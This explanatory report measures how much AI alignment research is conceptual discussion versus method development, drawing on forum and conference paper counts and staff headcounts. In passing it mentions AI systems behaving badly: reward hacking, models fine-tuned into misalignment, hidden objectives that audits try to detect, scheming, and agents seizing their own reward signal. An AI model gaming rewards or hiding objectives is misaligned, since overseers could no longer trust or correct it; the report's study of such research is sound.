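# How AI alignment research divides between discussion and method development

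## What counts as discussion, and what counts as a method?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers misuse, robustness, evaluations and, by some definitions, policy. Alignment researchers write essays on how future systems might go wrong, prove theorems about idealised agents, run experiments on language models and build training procedures. Critics often complain that the field produces too many essays and too few procedures, and some of these critics work in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of interviews by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists "an overreliance on overly theoretical argumentation" among the mistakes that participants named most often.

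The field began with writing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines far beyond human ability when nobody had anything close to one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. At that time the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked mainly on mathematics and philosophy, was nearly the whole of alignment research, according to the researcher Adam Shimi in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021). Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains in the comments that the mathematics came from trying to sketch how one would align an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the intellectual range of a person). The staff ran into puzzles about self-reference and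 counterfactuals, and tried to solve them before returning to the sketch.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and others restated the worry as five machine learning problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. From 2018, much of the writing appeared on the Alignment Forum, a curated website. In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues say that a substantial portion of the field's communication takes place there, and that the field began with work on conceptual foundations.

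A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* quotes alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's defence of MIRI's approach, which is that early researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. The commenter replies that some experiments could have come well before the field's turn to empirical work around 2021. For instance, researchers could have attacked Go-playing programs soon after the release of Leela Zero in 2017, or studied the internal workings of narrow models. This reply weakens the defence for the late 2010s but not for earlier years.

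### Six items and where they go

Discussion is informal writing about the alignment problem or possible solutions, without proofs, experiments or tools. Theory is formal work that states definitions and proves results. Discussion and theory make up conceptual work. Empirical work consists of experiments and measurements on AI models. A method is a procedure that others can apply to a model to make it better aligned or to check whether it is aligned.

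Discussion, theory and empirical work differ in their content, while a method is distinguished by what other people can do with it. An experimental paper therefore may or may not offer a method, and researchers in a field could stop writing essays and still produce few methods.

Two of the six items are clearly discussion. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and others (2019), is an essay on the risk that training might produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. *Concrete Problems* is a research agenda that describes problems and suggests experiments without running them. Calling these papers discussion is not a criticism, since a good deal of later technical work took its problems from *Concrete Problems*.

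The theorem is harder to classify. Garrabrant and others (2016) formalised reasoning under logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident one should be in a mathematical statement that one has not yet proved or refuted. By the definitions above, this is theory and therefore conceptual. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it. He calls research conceptual if experiments and formal methods can do little to check it, so that people can only think and argue about it. He counts mathematics as ordinary checkable science, yet he lists the Garrabrant paper as conceptual. These two judgements are probably compatible, because any competent mathematician can check the proof, but people can only argue about whether the formal definition captures the kind of reasoning that matters for aligning a real system.

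In one example of a model trained to misbehave, Betley and others (2025) trained language models further on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. The experiment is empirical and its result may be useful to know, but it is not a method, because nobody can apply the result to a model to make it safer. Marks and others (2025) come closer because they examined whether different auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models, and an auditing technique that works is a method.

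Evaluations are hard to classify for a different reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested language models for dangerous abilities. Other people can run such tests, which suggests a method, but a test of what a model can do does not show whether the model is aligned. In his March 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was enthusiastic about ARC's evaluations but classed them as governance because, he argued, they provide more time without directly attacking the technical problem.

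The training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they approve of. It is as clearly a method as anything in the list, but how far it counts as *alignment* is in doubt. Aschenbrenner says RLHF works pretty well on current models but expects it to fail on superhuman ones, because human raters will not be able to judge their work. Some alignment researchers objected when OpenAI began to call its RLHF-trained models "aligned", as they recall in the comments on Ngo's *Defining alignment research*.

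None of these labels measures how much thinking a piece of work took. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* described a case from neuroscience in which two repeatable measurements of how fast cells reabsorb a neurotransmitter gave about one millisecond and about ten. The commenter argued that repeating the experiments would never have resolved the conflict, because someone had to suspect that one of them was measuring something other than reabsorption. Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science is full of such thinking, but answered that his category concerns how people check a claim once someone has made it. Counting papers by label can therefore miss months of conceptual work in an "empirical" paper.

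### Shimi's split

Shimi proposed a simpler division in August 2021, between conceptual and applied alignment research. Conceptual research clarifies muddled ideas such as deception or power-seeking ("deconfusion") and looks for solutions to the problems this reveals. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment questions. He wanted the division to calm a quarrel, and he admits that in several conversations he had called the conceptual part "real alignment research", only to realise hours later that he did not think the applied part was fake. He argues that if only conceptual research succeeded, people would understand what to do but have no means of doing it in time, while if only applied research succeeded, they would have models they could build and study but no principled idea of what to be careful about.

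In an appendix, Shimi contrasts the split with an older MIRI picture in which researchers turn philosophy into mathematics and mathematics into engineering. Shimi argues that conceptual work is more than that, because clarifying an idea informally often helps more than formalising it. Bensinger quoted this line in the comments and disputed the account of MIRI behind it. He wrote that the MIRI post had never proposed to formalise all of philosophy, and that its main example, Judea Pearl's mathematics of causality, had itself cleared up a confusion. Shimi conceded some hyperbole, and the two ended up fairly close. If they are right, an essay without equations may be a complete contribution rather than unfinished theory.

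Bensinger also asked where to put software experiments that test ideas outside today's machine learning. Shimi answered that he was sorting pieces of research, not researchers, so the experiments count as applied and the reasoning around them counts as conceptual. Bensinger thought he might prefer two axes, one from existing kinds of AI to novel ones and the other from whiteboard work to coding.

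Shimi's "applied" does not quite match "empirical" either. He counted Steven Byrnes's post on how the human brain acquires values as applied research because it adapts neuroscience to alignment. The post reports no experiment on an AI model, so by the definitions above it is discussion. Two careful people could therefore classify the same posts and get different totals for each category.

### Three claims in one complaint

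Aschenbrenner wrote in his post that many people in alignment were doing theory with little connection to actual machine-learning models. He was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would get anywhere, and he saw "too much idle talk" and far too little effort to solve the problem. His complaint combines three separate claims: discussion makes up a large part of the work, most of it has little value, and this balance delays practical methods.

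Discussion might make up most of the field's output, have little value, or slow method development, and any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Forum posts could make up most of the output without being worthless or slowing method development, if a post takes an afternoon to write and the better ones save experimenters months. Nearly all discussion could also be worthless, but if there is very little of it, the loss to method development would be too small to notice.

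The speed claim can also be true on its own. Even a small amount of excellent theory delays methods if the few people writing it would otherwise have built a better training procedure. But the claim requires that the writers could and would have done the engineering. A philosopher who would otherwise have left the field does not slow method development by writing essays.

The value claim also does not match the division between conceptual and empirical work. Aschenbrenner was nearly as critical of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and compared it to securing a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics. He also saw a role for conceptual thinking in identifying methods that might still work on superhuman systems. Researchers would then test those methods on current models.

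### What to divide by

People who count alignment research disagree about the denominator needed to test the share claim.

Some counts of papers cover only alignment, and others cover all of AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including organisational processes and governance standards, and "AI alignment" for the technical problem at its core. AI safety focused on alignment at first and later took in technical governance and system safety, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Including robustness papers, which are mostly experimental, lowers the conceptual share. Including policy papers can raise it again, because they seldom contain experiments on models and some researchers count them as theory. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, describe their governance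 cluster as theoretical research, together with the clusters on foundations and on human values.

Even the narrow term has no clear boundary. Ngo argues that one cannot sort research by its effects, because important results tend to have unforeseen uses and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. A commenter suggested going by the researcher's goals instead. Ngo objected that one could then read all the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a leading figure in that area, and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Another participant considered Olah's work roughly irrelevant to alignment. Interpretability is a large body of empirical work, so leaving it out would raise the conceptual share a good deal, even though the amount of conceptual work would be the same.

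The sources a survey draws on can determine how much discussion and how much method development it finds. Navaie's plan for a survey of alignment papers draws its sample from RLHF, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. Conceptual work mostly falls outside these areas, so the sample will contain little of it, however much the field produces. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched a database of academic publications and kept papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed the challenges of achieving it. This excludes papers that train a better-behaved model without defining the term. Their "theory" category consists of arguments for ways of thinking about the problem, most of which would count as discussion by the definitions above. Kirchner and colleagues collected forum posts, blogs,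 wiki entries, talk transcripts and newsletter summaries as well as papers, though most of their analysis uses only the forum and one preprint server. According to Shimi, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment research, so a survey will find a lot of it in forum posts and hardly any in conference papers.

Finally, one can count items or hours. Suppose that in a field of six people, one person writes twenty posts in a year and the other five spend the year on two experimental papers. Discussion is then 91 percent of the output (20 of 22 items) and 17 percent of the effort (one of six person-years). Both figures are correct, and someone attacking or defending the field could quote either. The speed claim depends on the share of effort, because it is about how people spend their time. Researchers do not publish time sheets, so we have to estimate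 hours from headcounts and budgets.

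## How much of the published output is conceptual?

The two largest counts of published work differ widely on how much of it is conceptual. In a collection of forum posts and preprints from 2022, 64 percent of the items are on topics its compilers describe as theoretical. Among AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, under 3 percent are on similar topics. Both figures measure the share of items rather than research time. Neither count involved people reading each item to decide whether it contained a proof, an experiment or only argument.

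### Forum posts and preprints up to 2022

The higher figure comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They excluded their other sources because the forum and arXiv held much of the field's work in a consistent form. They expected little bias from this, since authors often repost or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

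A language model called SPECTER converted the title and abstract of each item into 768 numbers, so that texts on related subjects received similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used their first two to five paragraphs instead. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the items into five groups. The team named the groups only after the algorithm had formed them, based on who wrote most in each one and which words recurred.

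"Alignment foundations" covers attempts to clarify and formalize basic concepts. "Value alignment" covers working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it. "Agent alignment" concerns systems that act in an environment, usually trained with reinforcement learning, and "tool alignment" concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. The fifth group is AI governance.

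| Cluster | Items | Share of all items | Description by Kirchner and colleagues | Items by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | theoretical | up to 444 |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | theoretical | up to 165 |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | applied | up to 75 |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | applied | up to 163 |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | theoretical | up to 70 |

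The last column adds up the five authors' separate totals, so it counts an item twice if two of them wrote it together. The three theoretical clusters hold 2,041 items, or 64 percent of the total. If we treat governance as a separate field and remove its items from both the theoretical count and the total, the theoretical share falls to 59 percent.

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the forum posts and arXiv papers total only 2,845, and the paper does not explain the other 356 items. Counting papers once per author cannot be the reason, because many arXiv papers have several authors and the total would be far higher. The team may have included the 372 reports it gathered from outside arXiv, but that would give 3,217, so this is only a guess. The error cannot change the theoretical share much. The correct share is 59 percent if all the surplus items are in the theoretical clusters and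 72 percent if they are all in the applied ones.

More importantly, the algorithm grouped items by subject, so an essay about language models and an experiment on them can easily end up in the same cluster. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the essay on learned optimisation, is among the most prolific authors in the "applied" tool cluster, with 14 items. Kirchner and colleagues describe the "theoretical" value cluster as including work on designing methods. They acknowledge that items in one cluster may differ in methodology, and that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

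The 64 percent includes mathematics as well as discussion. Scott Garrabrant, whose paper on logical uncertainty consists of definitions and proofs, is the second most prolific author in the foundations cluster, with 95 items. The clustering does not separate the mathematical work among the cluster's 988 items from the informal essays, so a critic who objects to essays but not to theorems cannot use the 64 percent as it stands.

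The collection also lacks many recent papers. In the team's data, the number of arXiv papers falls sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts keeps increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed papers, since they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand. To find them, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these cite. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four. It also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics. The team then ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. With these included, the number of arXiv papers grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

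Adding these papers did not change the shape of the clusters, but the published cluster sizes do not include them. Applied work tends to appear on arXiv, so including them would probably lower the theoretical share. If all 4,621 papers were applied, the share would fall from 64 to 26 percent. The true figure was probably higher than 26 percent, since some of the added papers must be theoretical and, given the classifier's error rate, others are not about alignment at all. Still, 64 percent is better treated as a high estimate for early 2022 than as a midpoint.

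The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster wrote or co-wrote up to 45 percent of its items, with Stuart Armstrong contributing to 154. In the tool cluster, the top five account for at most 13 percent. If the five foundations authors' items in that cluster were removed, the three theoretical clusters would still hold at least 58 percent of the remaining items, so this concentration does not explain the high theoretical share.

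Counting each post or paper as one item can distort estimates of effort, because most Alignment Forum posts in the data have one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. Comparing author numbers is not entirely fair, because the forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019 and papers sometimes credit people who did little.

### Conference papers from 2019 to 2026

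The lower figure comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 on. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

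The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The number grew from 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3 percent) in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, and 999 of 11,979 (8.3 percent) in 2026. The 2026 count doesn't include that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) with 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goals and agency, has 27 papers in more than seven years, or 1.2 percent of the total. Including the 26 papers on policy and governance and the 8 on strategy and forecasting brings the count to 61, or 2.6 percent.

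These are subjects too, so 2.6 percent is only a rough proxy for the conceptual share. A paper that proves a theorem about how a weak judge can supervise a strong model belongs under scalable oversight (164 papers), not agent foundations. Multi-agent safety (45 papers) and scheming and deception (34) could also contain theory. Still, the conceptual share at these conferences is low on any plausible reading. Even if every paper under these three subjects were purely conceptual, which is surely false, the share would be 13 percent, before any allowance for theory papers on interpretability or training.

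A low share of conceptual papers does not imply a high share of methods papers. Alignment training and safeguards, the two subjects most clearly about ways to change what a model does, together account for 656 papers, or 28 percent. Many papers on interpretability and red-teaming may offer procedures for checking a model, but others only report a finding about one model. Someone would have to read the papers to tell them apart.

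Classification errors probably do not affect the result much. The post gives no error rate, and it describes the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination as inherently fuzzy. Because safety papers are rare, even a small error rate could add many mislabelled ones. If the model wrongly labelled 1 percent of the other 53,466 papers as safety, about 535 of the 2,328 papers counted as safety would be mislabelled. Removing them would raise the conceptual share only to 3.4 percent, even if all of them were empirical. The number of safety papers the model missed is harder to estimate. For example, it could label a decision theory paper as general capabilities if the abstract never mentions AI risk.

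The choice of venue has a much larger effect. These conferences accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, and an author whose essay is already on a forum has little reason to turn it into a conference paper and wait months for a decision. Reviewers also tend to look for a new result, which an essay seldom contains. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* notes that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work. It presents the data as a picture of how safety enters mainstream machine learning, not as a survey of the safety field.

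Conferences also leave out some empirical work. The conference data contain only 9 papers on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some flaw so that they can study it. On LessWrong, a public forum that also carries Alignment Forum posts, 771 posts had the "AI Control" tag by August 2026. Users apply tags more loosely than the classifier assigns subjects, and many of those posts will be discussion. Even so, a researcher who looked only at conference proceedings would greatly underestimate how much work there is on control.

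Most of the people who write the conference papers are also outside the group that critics such as Aschenbrenner had in mind. The team behind the count searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the trend. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety community, so the conceptual share at these conferences would remain close to zero even if that community wrote only essays from now on.

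### Reviews of the academic literature

Two reviews of academic publications involved people reading the papers, which makes their categories closer to types of work. Both stop in November 2023.

McKinlay and colleagues sorted papers on value alignment into theory proposals, methodology papers, reviews, research proposals and extended abstracts. They define a methodology paper as one that develops a specific technique for value alignment, which is close to what this report calls a method. Their database search returned 734 papers. They kept 128 after screening and added 44 from the reference lists of those papers, for a total of 172.

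According to one study, publication began in earnest around 2015 and has generally increased since. Most of the literature is methodology papers and theory proposals. The balance between the two changes from year to year without a clear trend, while reviews have become more common. By the study's account, academics were proposing techniques from early on and were still publishing arguments about how to frame the problem in 2023, which does not fit the common story that alignment began as philosophy and then turned into engineering.

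The selection rules weaken that conclusion. Papers that report a better training procedure without defining value alignment did not qualify, and such papers probably became more common once many groups had language models to train. The wider literature could therefore have shifted towards engineering without changing the balance in this sample. The rules also make theory proposals more likely to qualify than methodology papers, so the sample probably overstates the conceptual share of academic work on value alignment.

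For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383.

The two researchers call a paper theoretical if its conclusions rest on analysis, proofs, philosophical argument, a literature review or a conceptual framework without empirical validation. They call it applied if its conclusions rest on data. The largest group is applied algorithms, papers that develop a procedure and test it. Papers on safer ways to train agents in simulation form a separate category, which the researchers say they could also have counted as applied algorithms. About 10 percent of the papers present algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without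 any experiment. The corpus also includes theoretical frameworks, philosophical papers and a substantial number of literature reviews, so its conceptual share is well above 10 percent.

This review shows that the peer-reviewed literature contains a large amount of concrete work. The review is weaker evidence about alignment, because the search word "robust" brings in a lot of older engineering. The most common risk in the 383 papers is noise and outliers in data, and many concern classifiers that still work when some training labels are wrong. The least common category is undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on existential risk and on agents that modify themselves or seize control of their own reward signal. A robust image classifier is a method, but few alignment researchers would call it progress on their problem.

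Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety is broader than concern about existential risk, and their corpus suits that argument. They acknowledge that it omits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for some communities, and that a comprehensive analysis would include both.

The same gap was visible earlier. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found that interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, while reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) drew few papers. They recommended more concrete empirical work. They also noted that a good deal of interesting research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, and that MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work for security reasons. Because of that decision, even counts that cover forums miss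 some conceptual work.

### Forum posts since 2022

The most important missing number is the current share of Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts that are discussion. No one appears to have published a count of posts by type on either forum for any year from 2023 to 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* mentions the two forums only as a possible extension of the project.

Kirchner and colleagues extracted the forum posts for their analysis on 21 March 2022. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), the number of AI posts on LessWrong jumped the next month while other subjects stayed level. In 2021, none of the site's core tags had covered more than 30 percent of posts. By the time of the 2022 post, AI often filled nearly the whole front page. The 64 percent figure therefore describes a much smaller body of forum writing than the one that exists now.

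LessWrong's tags give some indication of how much forum writing is conceptual. By August 2026, 20,017 posts had the "AI" tag. Among more specific tags, "Interpretability" had 1,493 posts, "AI Governance" 1,132, "Decision theory" 590, "AI Timelines" 552, "AI Evaluations" 444 and "Agent Foundations" 345. Interpretability had more than four times as many posts as agent foundations, which suggests that much forum writing now concerns actual models.

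However, these numbers are not enough to calculate what share of posts is conceptual. A post may have several tags, the totals include all years since the site began, and tags indicate only a post's topic. A post tagged "Interpretability" might report experiments or argue that interpretability research is not worth doing.

Newer databases of papers do not fill the gap either. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) started with about 350 papers, added roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's language model Claude to read those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler acknowledges that blog posts are underrepresented because they rarely enter the citation network. The compiler also considers most of the papers insubstantial, but this criticism is of academic papers, not forum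 essays.

A team could settle the question with fairly little work. It could draw a few hundred posts at random from each year, have two people independently label each post as discussion, theory, empirical work or method, and report how often they disagreed. A language model could then use these labels to classify the remaining posts, as one did for abstracts in the conference project. Posts that mix types, such as a small experiment followed by ten paragraphs of speculation, would be the hardest to label.

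### How 64 percent and 3 percent can both be correct

| Source | Corpus | Period | Conceptual share | Likely bias as a measure of all alignment output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers | to March 2022 | 64% by topic; 31% for foundations alone | Too high, because many arXiv papers from after 2019 are missing |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 safety papers at three machine learning conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2.6% by topic | Too low, because it has no forum posts and files some theory under other subjects |
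| McKinlay and colleagues | 172 academic papers on value alignment | to November 2023 | Theory proposals are one of the two main types | Unclear: the selection rules favour theory, but the search left out forums |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers | to November 2023 | About 10% algorithms with proofs, plus frameworks, reviews and philosophy | Too low, because it has no forum posts and many papers on robustness |
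| LessWrong | 20,017 posts with the "AI" tag | to August 2026 | No count by type | Unknown |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the kind of publication counted. About three quarters of the 2,845 items that Kirchner and colleagues set out to analyse were forum posts, and the conference count contains none. They found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a corpus made mostly of posts will look more theoretical than one made only of conference papers, even when both cover the same field in the same year.

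The two corpora also barely overlap in time. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 2,214 date from 2023 or later, after the forum data end. The three conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so adding all of them to the 2022 collection would lower its theoretical share by about two percentage points. Some of the difference could therefore reflect a real shift towards empirical work after 2022. The rise of interpretability on LessWrong fits that explanation, but estimating how much of the gap the shift explains would require a count of recent posts by type.

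Differing definitions add to the confusion. *How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, explains that no authoritative definition of AI safety research exists. ETO therefore developed its own by having staff label articles over several rounds and training a classifier on their labels. Other teams drew the boundary elsewhere. The most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' agent cluster are Sergey Levine (55 items) and Pieter Abbeel (34 items), both best known for robotics and reinforcement learning. The conference classifier might well have put many such papers under general capabilities.

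People who learn about alignment from the Alignment Forum will mostly have seen essays and theory, at least until 2022, while those who follow the machine learning conferences will have seen hardly any. The 64 percent figure supports the first group's impression. Neither figure gives the share for the field as a whole, and averaging them would not help, because the result would depend on how many posts and papers were included.

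LessWrong's AI posts outnumber the conference safety papers by almost nine to one, so forum posts dominate any combined total. If 20 percent of the LessWrong posts were conceptual, the share in the combined collection would be 18 percent, and if 70 percent were, it would be 63 percent. The present conceptual share of published items therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the LessWrong posts are conceptual, which nobody has measured. Even with that number, the combined collection would be a poor sample of alignment research, because the "AI" tag also covers news and product reviews.

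## How are researchers and money divided?

Few people in technical AI safety appear to work mainly on theory or discussion. In the most detailed public headcount, about 2 percent of technical staff belong to groups that do mainly theory, and a generous reading of the same table gives about 7 percent. By contrast, 64 percent of the posts and papers that Kirchner and colleagues collected were theoretical by topic. A headcount comes closer to measuring effort than a count of items does, but it classifies organisations rather than their employees' individual work, and an employee of an interpretability company may well spend a month on an essay.

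### McAleese's headcount

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025, Stephen McAleese listed the safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. He estimated about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100.

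In comments on an earlier version of the post, McAleese explained that he used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organisations, then checked their websites himself. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. Many of the guesses are multiples of five. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the corrected table lists it once, with 30.

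The technical organisations still active in 2025 have 604 FTEs in total. Adding up the rows by McAleese's category labels gives the following division.

| Category | FTEs | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
| AI security, AI control and chain-of-thought monitoring | 36 | 6% |
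| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations and theoretical AI safety | 12 | 2% |
| All other categories | 33 | 5% |

The 12 FTEs in theory are at four small groups. Dovetail Research has 5, CORAL 2 and Orthogonal 1, all in agent foundations. The Alignment Research Center has the other 4.

A more generous count adds nine rows where much of the work is plausibly conceptual:

- PIBBSS (5) and ACS (5), which McAleese labels interdisciplinary
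- Vincent Conitzer's research group (8) and Softmax (3), on alignment among several agents
- the Meaning Alignment Institute (3), on value learning
- Formation Research (2), on the risk that AI locks in one set of values or rulers
- the British research agency ARIA (1), on provably safe AI
- Steven Byrnes (1) and Roman Yampolskiy (1), who each have a row of their own

These rows bring the total to 41 FTEs, or 6.8 percent. Some of these people run experiments, so the generous figure probably overstates conceptual work in the rows it covers. But the figure includes nobody else in the miscellaneous category, and if a quarter of the other 189 FTEs there were conceptual, the share would rise to about 15 percent. Conceptual researchers would be a majority only if the whole miscellaneous category were conceptual, along with another 73 people from groups that McAleese files under subjects such as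 interpretability and evaluations. Guesses that are off by a few people per organisation cannot produce an error that large.

The theory share was somewhat higher when Aschenbrenner complained about abstract work in March 2023. MIRI was then the largest agent foundations group in the data, with 10 FTEs. McAleese lists its technical work as closed in 2024 and counts 5 MIRI FTEs in advocacy from that year. Adding those 10 FTEs back to the 2025 table would raise the narrow share only from 2 to 3.6 percent.

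### Policy staff

Counting all non-technical staff as discussion would give a very different answer. Those 500 FTEs are about 45 percent of the whole field, or 46 percent with the 12 theorists included.

Policy staff should be left out of both the conceptual count and the total, because most of them are not writing informally about how to align AI systems. The largest non-technical organisation in the table is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, which oversees the European Union's rules for AI models. Drafting and enforcing such rules is not alignment research. Policy staff probably do not slow the development of methods, since few of them would otherwise be designing training procedures.

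Counting policy as discussion would also create a false trend. McAleese's non-technical estimate grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while his technical estimate doubled. The share counted as discussion would have risen from 25 to 45 percent even if no alignment researcher had changed what they did.

However, McAleese labels 161 of the non-technical FTEs "research", and some of these people, for instance at AI Impacts or the Forethought Foundation, write about how advanced AI might develop and go wrong. Counting all 161 as alignment researchers who do only conceptual work would make the conceptual share 202 out of 765 FTEs, or 26 percent. That is certainly too high, because the label also covers 15 FTEs at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and 20 at a policy think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers another 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,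 where an employee commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work is specifically about governing transformative AI.

### Who is missing from the count

Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted staff at the AI companies. His table lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15 percent of the technical total. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, judging from each company's research agenda and publications, and that his count might be too low because the companies were growing fast. He puts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety-related teams there, one of which is interpretability.

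Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his 2022 post. The commenter reasoned that if they rose because McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, his present total may be too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese said that he had added organisations, but also that his new model assumes each organisation has had its current size since it was founded. This assumption inflates the figures for early years even if no one is missing from the present total, so it weakens the commenter's inference.

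Universities are probably a larger gap in McAleese's count. An academic who works on technical safety objected that he had counted the people at safety organisations rather than the people working on safety. Many academics work on safety without calling it that. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of the week on new alignment methods but is missing from his table.

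Adding company engineers and academics would mostly lower the conceptual share. If the table misses another 604 people and all of them do empirical work, the generous share falls from 6.8 to 3.4 percent. But McAleese's table lists organisations, so it also misses people who write about alignment independently, many of whom do conceptual work. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, for example, have no row in it, though both appear under several theory agendas in Arb Research's review. Adding fifty such people instead would raise the generous share to 14 percent. Nobody seems to have counted these independent writers, so this gap matters more for the conceptual share than the exact size of any company's safety team.

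### The 2025 shallow review

Arb Research's review of the year to 30 November 2025 sorts the field by research agenda, meaning a group of people with similar methods or aims. The team collected all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts under the "AI" tag, all arXiv papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links, and people then checked and reclassified what was left. The published review has about 800 links under roughly 70 agendas, and includes estimates of staff numbers for most of the agendas.

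| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Links listed |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training models towards better outputs) | over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red-teaming | 100+ | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
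| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations (formal predictions of a network's behaviour) | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 |

The review lists nine agendas under theory and gives no estimate for one of them, agent foundations. The estimates for the other eight add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, and six of them have the same range of 1 to 10. Even if agent foundations had 10 FTEs, the highest total would be 83, which is less than the lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone.

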